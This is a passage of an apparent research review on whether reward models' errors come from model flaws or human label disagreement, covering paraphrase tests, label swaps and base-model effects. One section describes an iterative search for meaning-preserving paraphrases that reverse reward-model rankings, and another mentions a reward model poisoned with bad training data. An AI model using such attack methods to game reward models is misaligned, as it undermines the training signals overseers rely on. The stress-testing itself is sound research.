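| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 7% → 8% |

On safety, the penalty removed two thirds of the drop under paraphrase. A simpler method, adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the original scores, reduced the drop further, to 2.4 points. The human labels were identical before and after, so they didn't make most of this fragility inevitable. This result is some of the best evidence for the model-flaw explanation.

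The penalty lowers accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points, with the largest drop on safety. The retrained model is 3 to 4 points more accurate than the standard one in three categories, averaged over all the transformed inputs, but about 2 points less accurate on safety. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed inputs is the better guide to quality, since a model can do well on the original pairs by exploiting accidental patterns. They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and an LLM judge preferred the retrained model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

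Lower accuracy explains part of the improvement in the drops, because a less accurate model loses fewer points from the same number of flips. On Chat Hard, accuracy fell but the drop under paraphrase barely changed, so the estimated flip rate rose. On safety, the estimated flip rate fell by more than half, even after adjusting for lower accuracy.

The penalty would also stabilise the ranking of two answers that divide the public evenly, so fewer flips don't show that the labels were sound.

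### Tests that measure lost confidence

Rewording a prompt or response can shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing which one ranks higher. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in 26 models, mostly reward models but also a few LLM judges. For each pair, they calculated how much a change to the input lowered the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the labelled winner. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To judge whether an effect could be due to chance, they repeatedly reversed the signs of randomly chosen drops and counted how often the result was as extreme as the real one.

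Zang and colleagues made five changes to prompts, such as adding typos or a random username, and five to answers, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. On chat items, 22 of the 26 models became less confident by a statistically significant amount after translation, and 20 did after synonym replacement. Four models had no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes. Across all items, the researchers found the models robust on mathematics and code but brittle on chat and safety, which they describe as a contrast between objective and subjective domains.

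The effect size doesn't measure how often rankings reverse, so this contrast supports label disagreement less than it appears to. If rewording raises confidence by 0.3 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the effect size is 0, though many rankings may have reversed. If confidence falls by 0.01 on nearly every pair, the effect size can be very large even if every ranking holds. On evenly divided pairs, random noise would raise confidence in the labelled winner about as often as it lowered it. A significant drop in confidence therefore suggests that the change moves scores in a consistent direction, which is more likely to be a flaw in the model.

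The good results on mathematics and code also need checking against the models' original accuracy. A model that guesses on mathematics has no confidence for the changes to reduce, so it would count as robust on the test. Some of the changes also alter more than the wording. One expands an answer into a longer, more detailed version, which could repair a weak answer.

Zang and colleagues argue that a reward model's loss of confidence matters more in practice than its loss of accuracy. They used each of ten reward models to train one chatbot on clean data and another on altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the results. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk score and the relative performance of the chatbot trained on altered data was −0.88. The correlation between the change in accuracy and relative performance was only −0.26, which is not statistically significant for ten models.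 However, they deliberately chose five models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and leaving out the middle of the range usually makes a correlation look stronger.

### Paraphrases chosen to do damage

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead tests whether any harmless-looking paraphrase can reverse a ranking. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly. They identified the five words or word fragments in each answer that most influenced the scores, had GPT-4o reword the text at those points without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to 15 times.

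In one of the harmlessness pairs, a user says they feel better when drunk. The preferred answer suggests deep breathing instead of alcohol, and the other begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake". After the rewording, the advice in each answer was unchanged, but the model ranked the second answer higher.

| Reward model | Starting accuracy, harmlessness | Reversed by paraphrase | Starting accuracy, TruthfulQA | Reversed by paraphrase |
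|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. The search succeeded more often on these questions than on the harmlessness pairs. A fourth model, which other researchers had poisoned with bad training data, flipped at about the same rate on both. High flip rates on moral prompts alone therefore don't show that the moral content is responsible.

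The table also doesn't prove that reward models are more fragile on factual prompts than on moral ones. On TruthfulQA, the three models preferred the labelled winner much less than half the time. The researchers labelled a generated answer as worse if an automatic measure found it too dissimilar from a reference answer, so a true answer in different words could be labelled worse. The few pairs that the models got right at first may also have had small score gaps, which would make them easier to flip. The flip rates don't measure how often ordinary rewording changes a model's preference, because the search kept trying until it found a wording that worked.

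The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, to learn a small correction to the scores without retraining the reward models or collecting new human labels. The correction restored the original ranking in 21% to 65% of the held-out reversed harmlessness pairs and in 52% to 82% of the TruthfulQA pairs. Some of the reversals must therefore come from features that the models weigh badly, although many harmlessness pairs stayed reversed.

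### One-word answers to a question of taste

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested every possible one-token answer to a question instead of searching for bad wordings. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies, which contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One model ranked "LOVE" first, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

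Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference to the scores from any of the ten models. Replacing it with "worst" changed them a great deal, but that isn't fragility, because the question is different. However, the models don't treat the two questions as exact opposites. "Sonder", an obscure word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own, scores well as an answer to both.

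Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings with those of people on EloEverything, a website where users choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a reward model and the users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, two rankings with a correlation of τ put a share (1 + τ) / 2 of item pairs in the same order, which is about 65% for 0.29 and about 78% for 0.55.

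People surely disagree about whether the universe is greater than sliced bread. The site doesn't publish individual users' choices, so nobody can calculate how well one user's choices predict another's. Without that figure, 65% might be close to the maximum achievable or far below it. The users also saw pictures, and they aren't a representative sample of any population.

Some of the differences are hard to explain as a matter of taste. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that mentions of identity groups are common among the rejected answers in harmlessness data, so the models learned to penalize the mention itself. They also found that many models score common words higher, even after controlling for how positive the words are. Both patterns look like shortcuts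 that the models share.

The ten models' developers used different training data, so some of the differences between the models could come from different annotators rather than model error. Christian and colleagues found that models built on the same base language model gave more similar rankings, but comparing finished models can't fully separate the effect of the base model from that of the data.

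### How often ordinary paraphrases change a moral choice

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between personal obligations. The models did not score or compare answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The study is useful because it measured how often a plain paraphrase changes a decision before testing anything more elaborate.

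On the moral dilemmas, plain paraphrases reversed between 8.8% and 15.5% of decisions, depending on the model and on which part of the text changed. They reversed 16.5% to 29.0% of decisions about conflicting obligations. The effect of any special framing should be compared with such a baseline, because a framing that reverses 12% of moral decisions may have no more effect than ordinary rewording.

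Hwang and colleagues also recorded how far each model's probabilities moved. They asked each question several times and counted a shift as large if the probability of an option changed by at least 15 percentage points. On moral dilemmas, fewer than a quarter of the Llama model's flips involved a large shift. Most of its flips came from decisions already close to even, as the small-gap account predicts. For the Mistral and Qwen models, about half to three quarters of the flips involved a large shift. Near ties alone can't explain those flips, because rewording substantially changed what the model favoured.

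Descriptions that stressed the values behind the less favoured option reversed 33% to 43% of the moral decisions. Hwang and colleagues consider the facts unchanged by the rewording, but in one of their examples, a post "with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A careful person might well judge those two posts differently, so the plain paraphrases are the better test of fragility.

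### Accuracy on creative writing

In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P tried to remove correctness from the comparison. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. An automatic filter removed texts that ignored the prompt or had serious errors of grammar or fact. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

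The researchers take this as evidence that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. Whether the models are at fault depends on how much people agree about the pairs. Eleven trained annotators graded texts for creative quality from 0 to 3, and three of them graded each pair. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of the three preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

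The two-out-of-three rule is less strict than it sounds. If all three annotators have a preference, at least two must agree, even if they choose at random, so the rule removes only pairs with too many tied grades. The minimum score difference is a stricter filter, but *Beyond Correctness* doesn't make clear how the three annotators' grades are combined to calculate it. The annotators had also practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements, so the labels may reflect a shared set of instructions more than public tastes.

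The benchmark's most successful model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, gives a better indication of the ceiling. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and it reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. No model can be expected to beat the noise ceiling, so the English ceiling is probably at least about 80%. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair and each label were a majority vote of three, a ceiling of 81.8% would require about 73% of people to favour the preferred text. The standard models scored between 46.8% and 62.6% in English, so they were well below the ceiling.

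This doesn't establish that written reasoning fixes the problem. The 81.8% came from one model in one language, and the three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages. The best LLM judge reached 68.7% in English, and several judges designed for extended reasoning did no better than the rest. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may have learned what these particular annotators rewarded, or some pattern in the texts. The preferred texts vary far more in length than the rejected ones, despite the attempt to match their lengths.

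Two details also look unreliable. Two of the standard models have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same average, which suggests a copying error. The claim that models are wildly unstable between genres relies partly on Chinese poetry, where scores run from 18.2% to 90.0%. Nearly all of those scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre probably had only about 11 pairs. With so few, a model guessing at random will often score below 40% or above 60%.

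### Is 69% the limit on subjective chat?

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven reward models on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They selected about 10,800 English conversations about creative or everyday matters that didn't require technical accuracy. The reward models agreed with the user's vote between 60.0% and 68.7% of the time.

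Jia and colleagues blame contradictory preferences for the low scores. As evidence, they report that two annotators reviewed 50 of the conversations and considered both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. They also had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each answer, such as being detailed or concise, and the criteria for winning answers did not differ as a group from those for losing answers. If they are right, the best models may be close to the highest accuracy that single votes allow.

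Neither finding shows that people disagree about which answer is better. Two answers can both be acceptable while nearly everyone prefers the same one. The criteria could look alike even if all users had identical tastes, as long as those tastes varied with the question. For example, everyone may want detail in a travel plan and brevity in a birthday message, so "detailed" would describe the preferred answer in the first case and the rejected one in the second.

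The scores themselves suggest that most of the models had room to improve. RewardBench 2 is a later benchmark on which correctness matters more.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective LMArena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
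| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

All seven models faced the same votes, so the ceiling can hardly be much below the best score, 68.7%. The weakest model scored almost 9 points lower. The three best models on RewardBench 2 are also the three best on the subjective votes, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.8. If contradictory preferences were the main obstacle for all seven, better models would gain little on the votes. They do gain, but slowly, since the best and worst models on RewardBench 2 are 25 points apart on that benchmark and only 6 points apart on the votes. That would be consistent with a ceiling not far above 70%.

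Jia and colleagues also trained a model that receives a criterion along with the two answers. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to fit one of the answers, and the model chose that answer 97% of the time. Added context should raise accuracy if missing context caused the disagreement, but this experiment shows only that the model can match an answer to a description, not that users' real criteria would predict their votes.

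Users declared a tie in 21% of the conversations, but a reward model that outputs a decimal number will almost never give two answers exactly the same score. It will score one above the other even when they are equally good, and a chatbot trained on those scores will learn to prefer the higher-scoring one. A test that counts only correct rankings can't detect this. Researchers would need to compare the score gaps on tied pairs with those on pairs that have a clear winner.

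A second vote on each pair would settle much of the argument about the 69%. If a share p of people prefer one answer, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This never exceeds the noise ceiling for single votes, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. If the ceiling were 68.7%, two users would agree on between 57% and 69% of the pairs, depending on how the division varied from pair to pair. Agreement above 69% would therefore rule out a ceiling of 68.7%. Jia and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because LMArena's data contain only one vote on each pair.

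## Controlled experiments that change the labels, the base model or the context

Researchers can separate the influences on a reward model by changing one and holding the others fixed. If two base models trained on the same labels end up with different values, the difference can't come from the labels. Disagreement among annotators also can't explain why a model still ranks answers wrongly after researchers give it the information that settles the question.

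### The same labels on different base models

Developers build a reward model on a language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. In the study of one-word answers, one developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models on different bases. The model built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first.

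Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used 54 different wordings to ask the same ten public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, for the best or worst thing. They then compared how the models ranked words from a psychological dictionary. Its agency words, such as "success" and "ability", relate to individual goals, and its communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to other people.

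When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply scoring certain words highly regardless of the question. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43).

The Llama models lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words than agency words, 3.7 against 2.3 on average, while the Gemma models' top ten averaged five communion words and no agency words. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The Llama models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma models did as answers for both the best thing and the worst thing, so the difference doesn't seem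 to reflect a view about authority.

The lean towards agency or communion was present before reward training. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to the dictionary's nouns as answers. It appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the earlier versions, which had only been pretrained to predict text.

They also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₁ ideally produces a new model π₂ with

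π₂(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Apart from a constant and a scale, the reward is therefore log π₂(y | x) − log π₁(y | x). The researchers weighted this difference by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model would ever use didn't dominate. For "the greatest thing ever", the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B is highest for "Freedom". "Love" comes second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, at sizes from one billion to 70 billion parameters.

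Public reward models may differ in more than their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models on these words shrank early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never disappeared. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced it further. The researchers estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

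More training data may not always remove the differences that come from the base model. A reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after training on 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had added a training term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this may have preserved its leanings too.

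### Why shared labels leave room for different values

Labels constrain a reward model only through the pairs in the training data. Few of those pairs, if any, compare "freedom" with "love" as one-word answers. A model's scores for such words therefore depend on how it generalises from other pairs, and reward models trained from two different base models can fit the labels equally well but generalise differently.

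Labels from divided annotators also do little to correct a preference inherited from the base model. Suppose the base model starts with a score gap of 0.4 in favour of answer A. If annotators divide evenly, the best gap is 0, but the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.4 is only 0.02 above its minimum. If 95% of annotators prefer B, the loss at the same gap is 0.69 above its minimum. Correcting the inherited preference therefore reduces the loss much more when annotators agree. Enough labels would remove that preference in both cases, but a dataset with one vote per pair and few similar pairs may not provide enough.

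The experiment with identical data is strong evidence for the model-flaw explanation, since nothing about the annotators can explain why the Llama and Gemma models differ. It doesn't show which model is closer to human opinion, because the researchers didn't compare the models' rankings with people's. The tests also use single words, whereas reward models usually score long answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already found that much smaller differences in pretraining matter. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points. Yet when two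 reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Reward models can easily disagree on the best of 16 answers, because several may be almost equally good and a tiny change in scores can alter the winner. Random choices would differ about 94% of the time, so the reward models agreed considerably more often than chance. The result still shows that similar accuracy on familiar pairs doesn't guarantee similar choices elsewhere. Unlike the Llama and Gemma comparison, it gives no reason to expect the differences to favour particular values.

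Reward models can develop political leanings even when their labels have nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four sets of true and false statements, such as scientific facts, after removing the little political content they found. They used three sizes of the Pythia language model. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning statements on the same topics, and larger models usually leaned further left.

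Annotators' political disagreements can't have directly caused the political lean, because nobody labelled a political preference. Fulay and colleagues tested whether superficial wording could explain it by training a simple model on three-word sequences. That model reproduced the lean on one dataset but not clearly on the other three. They leave the cause open and suggest that the models may have learned political associations during pretraining. Alternatively, the test statements may differ in more than politics, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side sound more factual.

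### Swapping labels at random

The opposite design keeps the base model and changes the labels. Wu, who also ran the experiment on choice blindness, trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after swapping the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of the 160,800 training pairs. The test pairs kept their original labels. Wu used two base models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with two billion, and repeated each run with several random seeds.

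Some simple arithmetic predicts what should happen. If a share p of annotators prefer answer A and a researcher swaps a share s of the labels, A's share becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s, so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

As long as s is below 50%, the answer that originally had the majority still has it, so a perfect model trained on unlimited data would rank every pair as before, but with a smaller score gap. The table compares the ideal gaps with Wu's results for DeBERTa.

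| Labels swapped | Ideal gap, 95% majority | Ideal gap, 60% majority | Measured drop in accuracy | Rankings that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 0.41 | – | – |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.32 | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.16 | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu measured the average margin by which the labelled winner's score exceeds the loser's. According to the fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. In the ideal case, the score gap halves at about 15% for pairs with a 95% majority and at about 25% for nearly even ones, so the DeBERTa result is roughly as expected. The Gemma result is higher than the ideal case allows, perhaps because that model hadn't learned the full gaps even from clean labels.

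Wu describes reward models as insensitive to corrupted labels and warns that accuracy hides the damage. The warning is fair, because few developers would worry about a 0.9-point drop in accuracy, even though 11.3% of the rankings changed. Some of those changes would also occur between two clean runs with different seeds. But stable accuracy is not a defect in itself, because random label swaps leave the majority's preference in place.

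Random labelling errors that affect only the training data are a poor explanation for low accuracy. Swapping 30% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 4.5 points from a starting level of about 67%. Swapping 30% of the test labels instead would lower the same model's measured accuracy more, by about 10 points, because each swapped label makes a correct ranking count as an error, or the reverse.

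An earlier experiment with more datasets gave similar results. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped labels in four preference datasets and trained models with 350 million to seven billion parameters. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset, the average error in those probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and training on swapped labels reduced that overconfidence.

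More worryingly, swapping labels can strengthen the link between an answer's length and its score. In Wu's models trained on clean labels, the correlation between the two was 0.16, and it rose to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped. At 50%, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the score differences, was 0.39. Wu's headline comparison of 0.16 with 0.39 mixes these two measures. Still, labels swapped half the time contain no preference for longer answers, so a ranking by length must come from the base model or the training process. Labels from an evenly divided public would provide just as little guidance, and a reward model trained on them could also rank answers by length.

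### Do random swaps resemble real disagreement?

Randomly swapped labels resemble annotator disagreement in one respect. If 30% of annotators hold the opposite view to the rest on every pair, and each pair goes to one randomly chosen annotator, the labels will look the same as unanimous labels with a random 30% swapped. A reward model will learn the same ranking from both, with the same reduced gap between scores.

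Unlike random label swaps, real disagreement is usually concentrated on certain pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators' inconsistency as systematic and biased in particular directions. A reward model can learn such a bias, whereas random swaps contain no pattern to learn. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests more realistic noise in labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. Wrong labels are more likely when the two preferences are close in strength, and the paper's training methods still performed well.

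Wu also swapped all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's rankings, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. This is surprising because reversing clear preferences should mislead a model more than reversing close calls. Neither swap simulates a divided public well, since annotators who split 55 to 45 would give the minority label 45% of the time, not every time.

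Wu's clean condition wasn't really clean either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators only about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels were already noisy. If researchers and annotators erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. The swaps therefore added to a large amount of existing disagreement, and nobody knows how much of that was error.

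Label errors may reduce accuracy less on safety prompts than on most others. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the training labels with random ones, which reverses about a quarter of them, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Safety accuracy was 89.7% without noise and stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% at every noise level short of completely random labels. This suggests that the signal in safety labels is unusually clear, though the base model may also have already learned what a refusal looks like.

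### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used real differences of opinion instead of random errors. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100%. They trained language models to answer the questions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models.

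The trained models exaggerated the imbalance between the groups when they answered reworded versions of the training questions. If one group supplied 70% of the training answers, a model's answers would match that group's on more than 70% of the questions. The exaggeration remained when the researchers used the probabilities of all possible answers instead of only the most likely one. The models also shifted towards the larger group on questions outside the training set, but by less.

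The researchers then tried to remove a model's existing lean. Further supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, removed it when the training mixture was roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, barely changed the lean on the same mixture. Models with an extreme lean needed a clear majority of opposing answers before they sided with both groups equally.

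This follows from DPO's implied score for an answer, which is proportional to the logarithm of the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. If the labels divide evenly between two answers, their ideal scores are equal, so training should change both probabilities by the same factor. Any lean in the starting model's odds should therefore remain, even with unlimited data. In an ordinary reward model, the same labels would eventually bring the two scores together.

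Other work on language models also finds that early training has lasting effects. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects on value trade-offs than the feedback dataset or training method did. *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes most of a model's values to supervised training and finds that later preference training rarely changes them.

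### Supplying the missing context

When a split arises because annotators have different users or purposes in mind, researchers can supply that context and see whether the errors disappear. Pitis and colleagues express the idea as a limit on a reward model's error. Let Δ be the true score gap between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If c is the true context and ĉ is the model's guess at it, then

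|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context, and the second is the effect of guessing the context wrongly. Supplying the true context removes the second term, so any remaining error comes from the model.

To measure that error, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers whose ranking reverses with the context. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer emphasises nutrition and history, and the other emphasises the economics of the food industry. Each is better under one of two stated criteria, so a model that sees only the prompt and answers can't exceed 50% accuracy.

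| Model | No context | With a stated criterion | With a described situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model after training on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Human check on 100 examples | – | 97% | 95% |

The situations describe who is asking and why, so a model has to infer the criterion. People could do this, so ambiguity doesn't explain why the existing models often failed. Extra training on similar examples nearly eliminated the errors. On a separate dataset, the same training raised accuracy when context was provided from 67.9% to 78.7%, a useful but smaller improvement.

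The existing models also sometimes ignored the context altogether. When Pitis and colleagues told them to rate poor answers higher, the Mistral model still matched the usual preference in 65% of comparisons from LMArena (then Chatbot Arena). A model that followed the instruction would have matched that preference well below 50% of the time.

These contexts were mostly about what a particular essay or explanation should contain. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, applied the design to moral and cultural values. They built 18 value profiles from real responses to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to questions such as whether family is important, with one answer in each pair closer to the user's stated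 values. The researchers tested two trained reward models and four LLM judges.

With the full profile, the best model chose the right answer about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. When the researchers supplied only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. The full profile contained those same statements, so the gap of about 25 points comes from the models failing to find or use them among the others, not from missing information or a dispute over values. A human check found 98.6% of the sampled items valid, so bad labels are an unlikely explanation.

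The figure of over 99% is inflated, though, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly when given the relevant statements. Weaker models might choose wrongly on some of these even without the distracting material. The 75% figure also isn't a limit on what current models can do, because all six models date from 2025 or earlier. Asking GPT-4.1-Mini to reason in writing first raised its accuracy by five or six points when the profile included values.

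Without a user profile, the models tended to favour secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance. This isn't an error on the benchmark, because each answer is right for some users. Some profiles favoured one answer for its values and the other for its style, without ranking the two. Given these profiles, the models chose the stylistic match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. This isn't an error either, because the profiles don't settle which answer is right. But a developer might still worry about a reward model that gives more weight to a user's preference for brevity than to their religion.

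In newer tests, it matters just as much whether the context determines which answer is better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a user's personal criteria with one that violates them. The best model scored 75.94% in its strongest category, but it had no information about the user, so its errors don't show that it would ignore a person's preferences. It may have beaten chance partly because the answers that met the criteria were also better in general. Human raters gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with about 4.4 for the others.

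When Ma and colleagues added a user's past questions, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. Past questions don't fully determine what someone wants now, so failures with the raw history are weaker evidence of a model flaw than failures with an explicit profile. But extra information shouldn't make the rankings worse, and the recovery shows that the history contained useful information.

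A user profile can also change a model's choices for reasons unrelated to the profile's content. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator given no information about the user preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. That rate fell to 54.8% when the evaluator was given the user's true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of the shift. The remaining 43%, about three percentage points, didn't depend on the profile matching the user, so a test that only compares results with a true profile and no profile can overstate how well a model uses information about a person.

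## Comparing reward models and judges with a held-out human

The noise ceiling is hard to calculate from a few votes per item, but researchers can instead compare a model with a held-out annotator. They build the label from the other annotators' votes, then check how well the held-out annotator and the model each match it. Both are scored against the same labels, so if the model does worse, disagreement among the annotators doesn't explain the gap.

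Comparing a model with a held-out human can reveal a flaw in the model but can't rule one out. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, a perfect model, which always picks the more popular response, matches the majority vote of three people 64.8% of the time. A randomly chosen person matches it only 53% of the time, because that person often holds the minority view. A model that only equals one human may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

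### Direct tests of reward models

Researchers have rarely compared trained reward models with a held-out human. A weaker test compares two reward models on the same labels. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, tested a proprietary reward model and a public one on pairs for which a human had picked a clear winner. The proprietary model was 6 to 17 points more accurate in every category. On 376 general prompts, it scored 74.2% and the public model scored 59.6%. The labels alone therefore can't explain the public model's score, but without a second human vote on each pair, nobody can tell how much of the proprietary model's 26% error rate comes from the labels.

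*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected several votes per pair on graphic design, which is largely a matter of taste. Two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. HPSv2.1, a reward model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, matched the designers' majority 54.3% of the time. PickScore, another reward model, matched it 52.2% of the time, and six LLM judges that can read images scored between 50.9% and 53.9%.

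Zhu and colleagues put a single designer's performance at 74.1%, which would leave HPSv2.1 almost 20 points behind. However, their formula takes the share of designers on the majority side, so each designer's vote helps decide the label it is compared with. From the published vote counts, one can instead calculate how often a designer would match the majority of the other four, counting a tie as half a match.

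| Votes on the pair | Share of pairs | Match with own vote included | Match with own vote held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| Five designers tossing coins | – | 68.8% | 50% |

The difference comes from the closest votes. Holding out a designer on the winning side of a 3–2 vote leaves the other four tied, while holding out one on the losing side leaves the others three to one against that designer. The last row shows how misleading the first method is, because designers who tossed coins would appear to reach 68.8%.

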